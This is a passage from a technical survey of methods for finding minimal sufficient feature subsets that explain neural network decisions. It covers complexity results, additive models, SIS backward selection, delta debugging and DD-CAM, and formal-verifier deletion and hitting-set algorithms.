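Allowing a few replacements to change the decision doesn't make the search easier in theory. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, studied logical circuits whose free features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. For any required probability strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a sufficient subset of at most $k$ features exists is $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-complete. The NP part corresponds to searching among subsets, and the PP part to checking whether enough of the replacements keep the decision, which is hard to do exactly for even one subset.

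Sampling can largely remove the PP part, because much of its difficulty comes from subsets whose probability is very close to the required value $\rho$. If we accept either answer for a subset whose probability lies between $\rho - \gamma$ and $\rho$, then $2 \ln(3) / \gamma^2$ random draws are enough to judge one subset with an error probability of at most 1/3. For $\gamma = 0.05$ this is 879 draws, and about 5,500 draws reduce the error probability to one in a thousand. Neither number depends on the number of features.

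Even finding a subset close to the minimum size is hard. Returning all $d$ features gives a subset at most $d$ times as large as the smallest non-empty one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha > 0$. For $d = 784$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this factor is about 400. The theorem concerns growth as $d$ increases, so it doesn't rule out a better guarantee for any single value of $d$, but it suggests that a general polynomial-time guarantee could be only slightly better than that of returning every feature.

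The proof turns a logical formula into a classifier that outputs "yes" if the formula is satisfied or if every feature in a large extra block is 1. The input consists entirely of ones, and each variable of the formula is the AND of several input features. A variable is therefore 1 if its features are all fixed, and almost certainly 0 if they are all random, so we can set the variables almost however we like by choosing which features to fix. If the formula has a solution, a small subset is sufficient, but otherwise we have to fix nearly the whole extra block, which can be larger than that subset by as much as the proof requires. An algorithm that came reasonably close to the minimum size would distinguish these cases and so solve the satisfiability problem.

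These theorems assume uniform, independent features. Anchors instead samples from a distribution near the original input. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that their hardness results extend to Anchors for many such distributions.

### What this means for one trained network

A hardness result for a class of models means that, under the usual assumptions, no algorithm is fast on every network in the class and every input. It doesn't identify any particular network as hard, and the networks in the proofs are translations of logical puzzles, not networks trained on photographs or loan records. An earlier version of Wäldchen and colleagues' paper, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), notes that people regularly solve NP-hard optimization problems in practice. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work and would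 prefer an analysis that identifies which properties of a model make it hard to explain.

Ordinary training does not ensure that a network is an easy case. Solvers ran out of time on tiny MNIST networks that had been trained, so the difficulty is not confined to artificial examples. A method that must be fast on all networks therefore has to settle for a subset-minimal set, replace proof with sampling, or return a small set without any guarantee about its size. The alternative is to restrict the model.

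### Additive models

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small neural network and adds up their outputs:

$$f(x) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{p} f_i(x_i).$$

Each $f_i$ can be a complicated curve, but no feature affects another's contribution. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses this structure to find minimum subsets with worst-case sufficiency inside a small radius.

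Suppose each free feature may move by at most $\epsilon$. The most that feature $i$ can lower the score is

$$\Delta_i = f_i(x_i) - \min_{|y_i - x_i| \le \epsilon} f_i(y_i).$$

The free features can all take their worst values at once, so their drops add up. A subset $S$ is sufficient exactly when the drops of the features outside it sum to no more than $f(x) - \tau$, the margin by which the score exceeds the threshold. To keep as few features as possible, we free those with the smallest drops first.

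For example, suppose the margin is 1.0 and four features have drops of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the three features with the smallest drops uses 0.9 of the margin and leaves one feature. A deletion pass that frees the 0.9 feature first can't free any others, so it ends with three features, a subset-minimal set three times the minimum size.

Computing each drop exactly is difficult because $f_i$ is itself a neural network. The algorithm needs only the order of the drops, so a verifier narrows an interval around each one until no two intervals overlap. It can do this for different features in parallel. A binary search of the sorted list then finds where the kept features become sufficient, using on the order of $\log p$ queries to the full model. A standard deletion pass needs $p$ such queries and guarantees only subset-minimality, and a brute-force search for the minimum may need $2^p$.

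The logarithm doesn't include the series of queries that each feature needs to its own small network, which becomes long when two drops are almost equal. For ReLU networks, Bassan and colleagues prove that the total number of queries is at most linear in the size of the model's description. Binary search would work in any order, but without sorting, the subset it finds could contain unnecessary features. Bassan and colleagues give a different reason for sorting, that a subset built up in arbitrary order might switch from insufficient to sufficient at several points. This can't happen under their definition, because worst-case sufficiency is monotone.

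The table compares the algorithm with two deletion passes that use the same verifier, giving the average number of features kept and the average time per explanation on three tabular datasets. One pass takes the features in a fixed order, and the other orders them by the model's sensitivity to each feature.

| Dataset | Minimum subset | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
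| Breast cancer | 4.00 features, 36 s | 16.58 features, 635 s | 16.27 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.76 features, 133 s | 12.42 features, 474 s | 3.82 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5.59 features, 318 s | 15.60 features, 146 s | 9.45 features, 250 s |

On the breast cancer data, the minimum subsets are about a quarter as large as the others and take far less time to find. On the credit data, a good deletion order already produces subsets very close to the minimum size. On HELOC, the new algorithm finds smaller subsets but is slower than both passes.

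Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds and gave smaller subsets, but only 31% were sufficient on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. The samples can miss a narrow dip in one of the curves, which even a curve of a single variable can have.

### What interactions do to the result

An additive model can't represent a rule such as "a high income matters only if the loan is large". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* studies models that include terms depending on several features together, and proves that finding a minimum subset becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-hard again, as for general networks, even when each term depends on at most some fixed number of features.

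Adding the drops no longer works when two terms share a feature. In the paper's example, one term is −2 when the shared feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1. The other term is 3 when the feature is 0 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the decision is safe. Adding each term's worst case gives −4, which wrongly makes it look as if the decision could change.

One way around this is to accept the pessimistic calculation. The paper calls a subset strongly sufficient if the decision stays the same even when the free features can take different values in each term. Such a subset is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, and the drops add up again. An optimization solver can then find the smallest strongly sufficient subset in a number of rounds linear in the model's size. Because the standard is stricter, this subset may be larger than the true minimum.

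The other way is to limit how the terms overlap. If a and b appear together in one term, and b and c in another, the algorithm merges all three into one group. The groups share no features, so their drops add up exactly and the algorithm finds a true minimum. But it has to consider every combination of free features within a group. A group of 6 features has 64 combinations and a group of 20 has about a million, so the method is practical only if the groups are small.

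In tests on nine tabular datasets with models that include pairs of features, the method was the fastest on eight, but its strongly sufficient subsets were smaller on average than those of both deletion passes on only four. With small groups, the minimum subsets were smaller on all nine, as they have to be, and the method was the fastest on seven. The gain varied widely. On HELOC, the minimum subsets contained 21% of the features on average, against 55% and 62% for the deletion passes, and finding them took about a quarter of the time. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, they contained 15.7%, against 16.9% and 15.8%, and finding them took five times as long.

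These guarantees apply only to models built in this form, not to general networks that are already trained. Richer interactions bring an additive model closer to such a network but make the explanations harder to compute. On a bicycle rental dataset, raising the limit from two features per term to four increased accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930, while the largest allowed group grew from four features to six. The algorithm solved every case with up to three features per term but had much more difficulty converging with four.

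## Backward selection with a fixed baseline

Unlike the exact methods for additive models, Carter and colleagues' method works on any trained network because it uses only the model's score. Each test of masked sufficiency takes one run of the model, so most of the computation goes into finding a good order for removing features. Each subset the method returns is called a sufficient input subset (SIS).

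### Three nested procedures

The innermost procedure, BackSelect, starts with every feature in place. It masks each feature in turn, runs the model on each of the resulting inputs, and permanently removes the feature whose loss leaves the highest score. If $S$ is the current set, the feature it removes is

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i \in S} f(x_{S \setminus \{i\}}).$$

BackSelect repeats this step until no features remain, and it records the order in which they went.

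FindSIS then reads this record backwards. It starts from the fully masked input and puts features back, beginning with the one BackSelect removed last, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features form the SIS.

The outer procedure, SIScollection, masks the whole SIS and checks whether the remaining features still reach the threshold. If they do, it runs BackSelect and FindSIS again on those features alone; otherwise, it stops. The resulting subsets are each sufficient and share no features. Carter and colleagues require the subsets to be disjoint to keep the search feasible and the collection short enough to read, but this excludes any alternative that overlaps with a subset already found.

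On the admissions example, with a threshold of 0.50, BackSelect makes these choices:

| Features kept so far | Score after masking one more | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| WFEG | E 0.9890, F 0.9732, W 0.6105, G 0.5642 | E |
| WFG | F 0.9057, W 0.2933, G 0.2552 | F |
| WG | W 0.0426, G 0.0354 | W |
| G | G 0.0002 | G |

FindSIS puts back good grades, which score 0.0426, and then work experience, which brings the score to 0.9057. It stops there with the smallest sufficient subset, after 10 runs of the model instead of the 16 needed to try every subset. The other two features, first-time status and the exam, together score only 0.0060, so the collection contains a single SIS.

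Carter and colleagues prove that the method always finds a minimum subset when the score is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features, as it is here. They describe two other favourable cases, in which a model contains several detectors, each needing every feature in its own separate group. If the score is the highest detector output, the method returns one SIS per group. If the score is the lowest output, every group is necessary, and the method returns all of them together as one SIS.

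BackSelect does worse on the a-b-c example, where the threshold is 0.7. Masking a leaves a score of 0.6, masking b leaves 0.5 and masking c leaves 0.4, so BackSelect removes a first because that keeps the score highest. It then removes b and c in either order, since each scores 0.1 alone. FindSIS puts b and c back, reaches only 0.6, then adds a and returns all three features. But a alone scores 0.9, so it would have been sufficient. BackSelect never ran the model on a alone because it had removed a in the first step.

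A forward search, which starts with no features and adds whichever one raises the score most, would have found {a} in its first step. But Carter and colleagues prefer a backward search because features often matter in combination. Suppose two words affect the score only when both are present. Adding either one to an empty review doesn't change the score, so a forward search has no basis for choosing it. But masking either one in the full review lowers the score, so a backward search tends to keep both.

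### What the two propositions secure

Carter and colleagues want a collection to meet three criteria:

1. Each subset in it reaches the threshold by itself.
2. No proper subset of any of them reaches the threshold.
3. The features outside the collection, taken together, fall short of the threshold.

The first criterion holds because FindSIS doesn't stop until the score reaches the threshold. The third (their Proposition 2) holds because SIScollection doesn't stop until the score on the remaining features is below the threshold.

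The method meets the second criterion only approximately. The criterion requires each SIS to be subset-minimal, but Proposition 1 states that it is one-step minimal, meaning that removing any single feature takes it below the threshold. By the same proposition, the SIS is also the smallest sufficient subset that BackSelect evaluated in that round.

The proof uses the order of removal. Let $S$ be the SIS and $i$ the feature that FindSIS put back last. Without $i$ the score was below the threshold, since otherwise FindSIS would have stopped one feature earlier. BackSelect removed $i$ from $S$ because this left the highest score, so removing any other feature also takes the score below the threshold. The same argument covers the smaller subsets that BackSelect tried, because it continued with the best one at each size, and FindSIS found all of those insufficient.

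In the a-b-c example, Proposition 1 doesn't rule out {a}, which is two removals away from the full set.

Proposition 2 also does not guarantee that no further SIS exists outside the collection, although Carter and colleagues call the collection complete in this sense. Completeness would follow if masked sufficiency were monotone. But if a search on a larger input left only two features like a and b, which are insufficient together, SIScollection would stop and leave {a} out of the collection even though {a} is sufficient.

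### Why the selection runs to the end

BackSelect could save some work by stopping as soon as removing any one remaining feature would take the score below the threshold. The subset at that point would also be one-step minimal, but it might be much larger than necessary because the score can recover as more features are removed.

Carter and colleagues give an example with a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. As BackSelect masks more pixels, the network's score for "9" falls below 0.7 and later rises above it again. Stopping at the first drop would give a subset that scores 0.700, while running to the end gives a considerably smaller one that scores 0.704 and shows more clearly which strokes the network responds to. The score can recover because some of the remaining pixels may lower it when combined with the others, so masking them raises it.

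Continuing after the first drop takes little compute, since each round needs only as many runs as there are features left. If the first drop came with 100 of 784 pixels remaining, the rest of the selection would take about 5,000 of the more than 300,000 total runs. *DD-CAM* describes the method as removing features "until the confidence drops", which omits this continuation.

The score usually changes more simply on the beer reviews. Backward selection first removes mostly words that count against a positive rating, and it can then remove most of the others without changing the prediction. The score then falls quickly and steadily as the last few words are removed.

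### The number of model runs

The first round of BackSelect takes $p$ runs of the model, the next takes $p - 1$, and so on. One SIS therefore takes

$$p + (p - 1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{p(p+1)}{2}$$

runs. FindSIS needs no new ones if BackSelect has stored its scores. For a 784-pixel digit the total is 307,720. Finding $k$ subsets takes on the order of $p^2 k$ runs. The runs within a round don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, but the rounds themselves have to follow in sequence.

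This is practical for short texts and small images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, one SIS takes about 525,000 runs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) report in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that this takes 30 to 60 seconds per image. They also wanted to explain classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At the image size they used, 299 by 299 pixels, one SIS would take about 4.0 billion runs. At the speed of the CIFAR-10 networks, that would take between two and a half and five and a half days per image, and ImageNet networks are slower.

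### Batched Gradient SIS

Carter, Jain and colleagues developed Batched Gradient SIS for the larger images. It modifies BackSelect by using a gradient instead of trying each pixel separately, and by removing $k$ pixels per round instead of one.

Let $M_i$ be 0 if pixel $i$ is still in place and 1 if it is masked. The baseline is zero, which is the average colour after the usual rescaling of the data, so the network receives $u_i = x_i(1 - M_i)$ for each pixel. For a grey image, the derivative of the score with respect to the mask is

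$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M_i} = -x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i},$$

and for a colour image it is the sum of this expression over the three colour channels. The derivative estimates how much the score would change if pixel $i$ were masked. A single backward pass through the network, the computation that training also uses, gives the estimate for every pixel at once. The algorithm masks the $k$ pixels with the highest values, recomputes the gradient, and continues until the whole image is masked. FindSIS then puts the blocks back in reverse order.

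With $k = 100$, an ImageNet image takes 895 gradient computations. Carter, Jain and colleagues processed 32 images in one to two minutes on ten GPUs.

The subsets are still sufficient, because FindSIS runs the network on the masked image before returning them. But they need not be one-step minimal, for three reasons. First, the derivative describes the effect of masking a pixel very slightly, which can differ from the effect of masking it completely. Second, the algorithm estimates each pixel's effect separately but removes 100 pixels together. If two pixels carry the same evidence, removing either one alone has little effect, so the algorithm may give both high values and remove them in the same round, losing the evidence. Third, FindSIS puts back whole blocks, so even with a perfect order the last block could contain up to 99 unnecessary pixels.

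The last of these problems is minor for most ImageNet photographs, since the average subset in their tests covered about 9% of the image, or 8,200 pixels. Errors in the order could matter more. Carter, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets may be larger than those the exhaustive method would find, but they had no exhaustive result on ImageNet to compare with.

Even the exhaustive method can depend on implementation details. With one CIFAR-10 network, the pixels that survived longest clustered along the bottom edge of the images. Carter, Jain and colleagues suspected that many removals left exactly the same score and that their program always broke these ties the same way. They added tiny random numbers to the scores, with a variance of $10^{-12}$, and ran the selection again on 1,000 images. The surviving pixels were now more concentrated in the centre, which indicated that the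 cluster at the edge had come largely from how the program broke ties.

### Beer reviews and a comparison with attributions

In the 2019 paper, Carter and colleagues tested the method on text, DNA and images. For text, they trained a recurrent network, which reads word by word, on 70,000 beer reviews to predict the reviewer's rating of the aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. They explained predictions of at least 0.85 on a separate set of 994 reviews, using the average of all word vectors as the baseline. Most reviews had one or two subsets.

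They compared the method with two well-known attribution methods. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients of the score along a straight path from the baseline to the input. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the scores. For a third ranking, they masked each word of the review once and recorded how far the score fell.

Carter and colleagues compared the rankings in two ways. In the first, they took as many of the top-ranked words as the SIS contained. At this equal length, the words chosen by the other rankings often fell far below the threshold. In the second, they gave each ranking to FindSIS, which added words from the top until the score reached 0.85. All the resulting subsets were then sufficient, and the difference appeared in their length:

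| Source of the ranking | Median share of the text | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| BackSelect | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking each word once | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

The comparison favours BackSelect, which orders words by the same masked scores that the test uses. LIME deletes words instead of replacing them with the average vector, so it measures a somewhat different effect. Integrated gradients is at a larger disadvantage because Carter and colleagues summed the absolute values of its scores for the 100 numbers that represent each word. A word that strongly lowers the rating therefore ranks as high as one that strongly raises it. This may explain part of the difference in length, including for the review where integrated gradients needed almost 90% of the text.

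Masking each word once did nearly as well as BackSelect, though it takes only 150 runs for a 150-word review and BackSelect takes 11,325. Its median subset length is more than halfway from LIME's to BackSelect's. Its subsets lack the guarantee of Proposition 1, but they may be good enough when only a short explanation is needed.

People had also marked the sentences about aroma in these reviews. Carter and colleagues ran the network on the marked sentences alone and compared the score with that of the full review. The difference varied widely. In one review the score fell from 0.928 to about 0.62, so the marked sentences weren't enough for the network. A larger share of the SIS tended to lie within the marked sentences when their score was closer to that of the full review (correlation 0.49).

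### DNA and known binding patterns

The DNA experiment had a better standard of comparison, because biologists already know much of what a good classifier should respond to. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA and helps control which genes are active. Each factor binds most readily to a short pattern of bases, called a motif. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, each containing 101-base DNA sequences labeled by whether a particular factor binds to them. They trained one convolutional network per dataset and explained the predictions in the top 10%. To mask a base, they gave equal weight to A, C, G and T, which is also the usual way to represent an unreadable base.

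They compared each explanation with the known motif from a public database, JASPAR. A motif gives a probability $M_i(j)$ for each base $j$ at each position $i$. The explanation $R$ gives probability 1 to the observed base at a position it keeps, and 1/4 to every base at a position it masks. After aligning the two, they computed

$$\mathrm{Div}(R, M) = \sum_i \sum_j R_i(j) \log \frac{R_i(j)}{M_i(j)}.$$

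The divergence is 0 if the two agree exactly and increases the more they differ. SIScollection's explanations had significantly lower divergence than those of every other method, with $p \le 10^{-5}$ in each comparison across the 422 datasets. They were also shorter than the subsets that integrated gradients needed to reach the threshold.

These two results overlap because each unnecessary base outside the motif adds $\log 4$ to the divergence, so the measure rewards short explanations as well as correctly placed ones. Length can't explain everything, though, since the comparison also included attributions limited to the same number of bases as the SIS. The experiment also assumes that an accurate network must rely on the motif. If a network used some other regularity in the data, a faithful explanation of that network would score badly.

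### Digits and differences between models

Carter and colleagues explained the decisions of a convolutional network that had 99.1% test accuracy on MNIST. They also altered an image of a 9 so that the network confidently classified it as a 4. The subsets reveal how the attack worked, which isn't apparent from looking at the altered image. They contain strokes like those the network normally uses to recognise a 4.

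Carter and colleagues also looked for patterns across many images by clustering the subsets by pixel location. For this they trained a second network, a multilayer perceptron, whose architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. It reached 98.3% accuracy. When they clustered both networks' subsets for the digit 4, most clusters contained subsets from only one network. The convolutional network relied on connected strokes in a small part of the digit, while the perceptron relied on pixels spread across the whole shape. A subset that was sufficient for one network usually wasn't sufficient for the other.

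A similar difference appeared in the beer reviews. For the convolutional network, a single word of general praise was often sufficient. "Delicious" was sufficient 56 times, but never for the recurrent network, whose sufficient subsets were more often combinations of words about aroma. The two networks had almost the same error on the test reviews, so test error alone would not have shown that the convolutional network was more likely to confuse a good smell with a good taste.

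### Delta debugging

BackSelect always takes $p(p+1)/2$ runs, even when half of the input is irrelevant. Delta debugging, a technique for shrinking inputs that crash a program, can discard large parts of an input in a single test. It was first used to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser, according to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), which applied it to the inputs of a machine-learning model. For a prediction, each test checks whether the model still makes the same decision instead of whether the program still crashes.

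The standard algorithm, ddmin, begins by splitting the features into $n = 2$ parts of about equal size. It then goes through these steps:

1. Test each part alone. If one is sufficient, discard everything else and start again on that part with $n = 2$.
2. Otherwise, test what remains after removing each part. If one of these remainders is sufficient, continue with it and reduce $n$ by one, but not below two.
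3. If neither step helps, double $n$, up to the number of features left, and try again with the smaller parts.
4. Stop when every part is a single feature and none can go.

The last round tries removing each element of the final set on its own, so the result is one-step minimal even though masked sufficiency is not monotone. Proposition 1 gives an SIS the same kind of minimality. The algorithm also needs to know only whether each test passes, so it works when the model's decision is available but its score is not.

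The number of tests delta debugging needs depends heavily on the input. Zeller, who co-invented it, gives $p^2 + 3p$ tests in the worst case and $\log_2 p$ in the best. For 784 pixels, that is 617,008 and about 10. The worst case therefore takes about twice as many tests as BackSelect. Delta debugging is faster when a few features are enough and the search can discard most of the others in large groups.

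In the a-b-c example, ddmin finds {a} however it first splits the features. It may test a alone first, or it may test a pair such as {a, b}, which fails, and then move on to single features. BackSelect misses {a} because it reaches small subsets only by removing features one at a time. On other inputs BackSelect can do better, since ddmin accepts the first reduction that works without comparing scores. Neither algorithm guarantees a minimum subset.

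### DD-CAM: the same search inside the network

*DD-CAM*, which appeared in February 2026, applies delta debugging to units near the end of an image classifier. In a convolutional network, the units are feature maps, grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. In a vision transformer, they are the 196 vectors that represent patches of the image. The search masks units by setting them to zero, and a set of units is sufficient if the network's top class stays the same when all the others are masked. Each test runs only the last part of the network because the earlier layers' outputs don't change.

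The search tests what remains after removing a part. It never tests a part alone, except when there are only two parts and removing one leaves the other. In the paper's example, only units 2 and 4 of eight are necessary. The search first discards units 5 to 8 together, then unit 1, then unit 3. Following the steps of the published algorithm takes 11 tests, compared with 36 for BackSelect. Because the search doesn't test single parts, it can miss a smaller sufficient subset. In the a-b-c example, this version finds {a} if the first split separates a from b and c, but returns all three features if the first split puts a and b together.

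For networks in which each unit contributes separately to the final scores, *DD-CAM* uses a faster variant that tests every unit once, in sequence. The paper claims that this variant is also one-step minimal, but it isn't always. Suppose three units contribute +1, +2 and −2.5 to the top class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 0.5. Removing the first unit would make the lead −0.5, and removing the second would make it −1.5, so the variant keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the lead to 3. The first unit could now be removed too, but the variant doesn't test it again. Repeated passes would restore the guarantee.

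After the search, *DD-CAM* weights each remaining unit by how much its removal lowers the class score and combines the units into a heatmap over the image. The evaluation compared these heatmaps with those of seven class activation mapping methods, which build a similar map from all the units. It used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, eight networks in three groups and six measures, and *DD-CAM* came first in 15 of the 18 combinations of group and measure. Some of its leads were large and others negligible. When the transformers received only the highlighted content, their average loss of confidence was 0.083 with *DD-CAM* and 0.138 with the best competitor. In one group, the share of images for which confidence increased was 0.3120 with *DD-CAM* and 0.3113 with the best competitor. *DD-CAM* took between 1.5 and 1.9 seconds per image, while most of the gradient-based methods took a few hundredths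 of a second.

In a second test on 1,000 chest X-rays, the heatmaps matched the areas radiologists had marked better than any competitor's did, though the match was still rough. The overlap between the two areas, divided by the total area they cover, averaged 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the best competitor.

These tests evaluate the heatmap, but the guarantee applies to the set of units. A unit near the end of a network can combine information from much of the image, and in a transformer each patch vector already contains information from other patches. The units can therefore be sufficient even if the highlighted pixels are not sufficient as an input. Working inside the network does avoid having to choose a replacement colour for missing pixels, since zero is a natural value for an inactive unit.

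### Shortening a prompt

Delta debugging can also shorten the instructions given to a language model. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (September 2026), applied ddmin to a few-shot prompt, which shows a model worked examples of a task before asking it to do the same. The examples totaled 1,749 characters and taught the model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Because text can be shortened, the search deleted characters and needed no baseline. It accepted a deletion only if the model gave its original formulas for two test requests, and gave them again when asked a second time. Across six models and two settings for the randomness of the output, it removed an average of 65.3% of the characters (range 38.4% to 87.3%). These figures come from a single prompt, so other prompts may contain much less to remove. Passing twice also didn't guarantee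 that a shortened prompt would keep working. In ten further runs at the less random setting, only four of the six models reproduced the original result every time.

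## Deletion checked by a formal verifier

BackSelect and delta debugging test a subset by running the model on one masked input. Worst-case sufficiency concerns every replacement in the domain, usually infinitely many, so test runs cannot prove it. A verifier can, because it either proves that a network has a property on a whole region of inputs or finds a counterexample. If a verifier replaces the test run, deleting features one at a time yields an abductive explanation, which is a subset-minimal set of features with worst-case sufficiency.

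### Turning a network into constraints

A verifier works from the network's weights instead of sample outputs. The only nonlinear step in a ReLU network is replacing negative sums with zero, so Ignatiev and colleagues can translate the network into a mixed integer linear program (MILP), a standard type of problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables.

One of the neurons in their example computes $y = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$. The translation adds a variable $s$ for the negative part of the sum and a switch $z$ that is either 0 or 1:

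$$2x_1 - x_2 - 1 = y - s, \qquad y \ge 0, \quad s \ge 0,$$

$$z = 1 \Rightarrow y \le 0, \qquad z = 0 \Rightarrow s \le 0.$$

For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the sum is 1. The equation alone would allow both $y = 1$, $s = 0$ and $y = 5$, $s = 4$, but the switch excludes the second solution because it forces either $y$ or $s$ to be zero. For $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the sum is −2, and the only solution is $y = 0$ and $s = 2$. In both cases, $y$ equals the neuron's output.

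Doing this for every neuron gives a set of constraints that only the network's real computations satisfy. To test a subset, we add constraints requiring each kept feature to equal its value in the original input, each free feature to lie within its range, and some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. A solution is a counterexample, an input that shares the kept features but can get a different decision. If no solution exists, the subset is sufficient.

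The switches make the problem hard. Once each switch has a value, the network is linear and the solver can quickly determine whether a counterexample exists, but 20 neurons allow about a million combinations. Most verifiers use branch and bound to avoid checking them all. They set one switch at a time, compute bounds on the network's output, and abandon a branch as soon as these bounds rule out a counterexample.

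### The deletion pass

The algorithm starts with all features fixed at their values in the input and goes through them in some order. For each feature, it takes these steps:

1. Let the feature vary over its range, together with the features that are already free.
2. Ask the verifier whether any input in this region changes the decision.
3. Leave the feature free if the verifier proves that none does, and fix it again if there is a counterexample.

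A single pass of $p$ queries is enough because worst-case sufficiency is monotone. Each freed feature makes later queries harder because it enlarges the region the verifier has to cover. The pass also does not show whether some other sufficient subset is smaller.

### Finding a minimum set from counterexamples

To find a minimum subset, Ignatiev and colleagues use the counterexamples that the deletion pass discards. A counterexample differs from the input in certain features, and every sufficient subset must contain at least one of them, because a subset that contains none leaves the counterexample possible. A set of features is a contrastive explanation if changing them can change the decision while the rest stay fixed, and if no feature can be dropped from the set without losing this property.

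The algorithm collects these sets of changed features as it goes. In each round it computes the smallest hitting set, meaning the smallest set that includes at least one feature from every set collected so far, and asks the verifier whether this candidate is sufficient. If not, the new counterexample adds another set to the collection. On the admissions example, with a threshold of 0.50, a run could look like this:

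| Candidate | Counterexample | Set to hit |
|---|---|---|
| empty subset | "no" for W and G, score 0.0060 | W or G |
| W | "no" for E and G, score 0.2552 | E or G |
| G | "no" for W and F, score 0.1438 | W or F |
| W, G | none | |

The result is a minimum subset because every sufficient subset has to hit all the collected sets, and no set smaller than the last candidate does. In the run above, the candidates {W, E} and {F, G} also hit all three sets, and choosing either would have led to at least one more round. The method may need exponentially many verifier calls, and each round also has to compute a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard.

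### The first results on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They used 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and allowed 30 minutes to explain all the examples in a dataset. With a MILP solver, the deletion pass succeeded on every dataset and averaged less than a second per explanation. The hitting-set algorithm ran out of time on three of them.

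On the nine datasets where both succeeded, the subset-minimal sets contained about 58% of the features on average and the minimum sets about 53%. The minimum sets could take far longer to find. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, they averaged 9.4 features instead of 11.4, but took an average of 2.89 seconds to find instead of 0.06. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage of minimum sets was questionable given the computation they required.

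On the two-digit MNIST networks, no solver found a minimum set within an hour, but one deletion pass took an average of 52.86 seconds, or about 0.07 seconds for each of its 784 queries. The explanations kept an average of 63.92% of the pixels, or about 500. A second type of solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic, did not finish a single explanation within the hour.

These figures are for free pixels that can take any value. Several of the faster methods below let each pixel change only within a small radius, which makes the queries easier and the sets smaller, so their results can't be compared directly with the 63.92%. In one MNIST experiment by Bassan and colleagues, increasing the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 raised the average explanation size from 59 to 219 pixels and the computation time from 53 to 110 seconds.

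### A lower bound from single features and pairs

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, run a second search alongside the deletion pass to find out how far its result can be from the minimum. The search first looks for single features that can change the decision on their own, which every sufficient subset must contain. These queries are fast because all the other features stay fixed. It then looks for pairs of features that can change the decision together, and every sufficient subset must contain at least one feature from each pair. The minimum subset is therefore at least as large as the number of single features plus the smallest number of features needed to include one from every pair.

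The admissions example has no such single features, since any three features are enough for admission. Every pair except first-time status and the exam can change the decision. No single feature is in all five of these pairs, but each pair includes work experience or good grades, so the lower bound is two. If a deletion pass ended with three features, this bound would prove that its set is at most 1.5 times the minimum size.

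Bassan and Katz tested networks with two hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They used the 100 images in each collection on which the network was least confident. After an hour, the sets were at most 1.61 times the minimum size on average for MNIST and 1.19 times for Fashion-MNIST. This guarantee is much weaker than finding the minimum, but it is useful for networks where the hitting-set algorithm is impractical.

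The lower-bound search also saves queries in the deletion pass. The pass can skip any feature that must be in every subset, and once it has freed one member of a pair, it can keep the other without a test. It can also reuse a counterexample by holding the free features at the values that just changed the decision and checking whether changing one more feature changes it again. If so, that feature has to stay. This check is fast because almost every feature is fixed.

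With these shortcuts and a binary search, the verifier decided 40.4% more features within the hour than it did with the method of Ignatiev and colleagues, and the sets were 9.7% smaller. Bassan and Katz also tried grouping pixels into segments and freeing whole segments at once. No run timed out with this grouping, but the explanations covered more of the image.

### Ordering the features and testing blocks

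The binary search depends on an order that puts the least important features first, so that a long run of them can usually be freed before one has to stay. By monotonicity, freeing more features cannot restore a guarantee that has been lost, so a binary search can find the first necessary feature. With 784 pixels, this takes about ten queries, however many pixels it frees.

VeriX (2023), which uses a verifier to explain neural networks, frees features one at a time, starting with those the prediction is least sensitive to. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues found that this order produced subsets averaging 153 pixels in 90 seconds, compared with 231 pixels in 98 seconds when the search took the pixels in their usual order.

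Boumazouza and colleagues say that VeriX's successor, VeriX+ (2024), had the best trade-off between explanation size and computation time before their own method. VeriX+ splits the remaining features into two blocks and tries to free a whole block with one query. If this fails, it splits the block again. It finds the same subset as testing features one at a time in the same order, usually with fewer queries. The saving disappears when there are many necessary features and they are scattered, because most blocks then contain at least one and the search still has to test features individually.

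VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older divide-and-conquer algorithm for reducing a set of constraints to a minimal one. QuickXplain can return smaller subsets but takes longer because it verifies both halves of a split.

### Making each query easier

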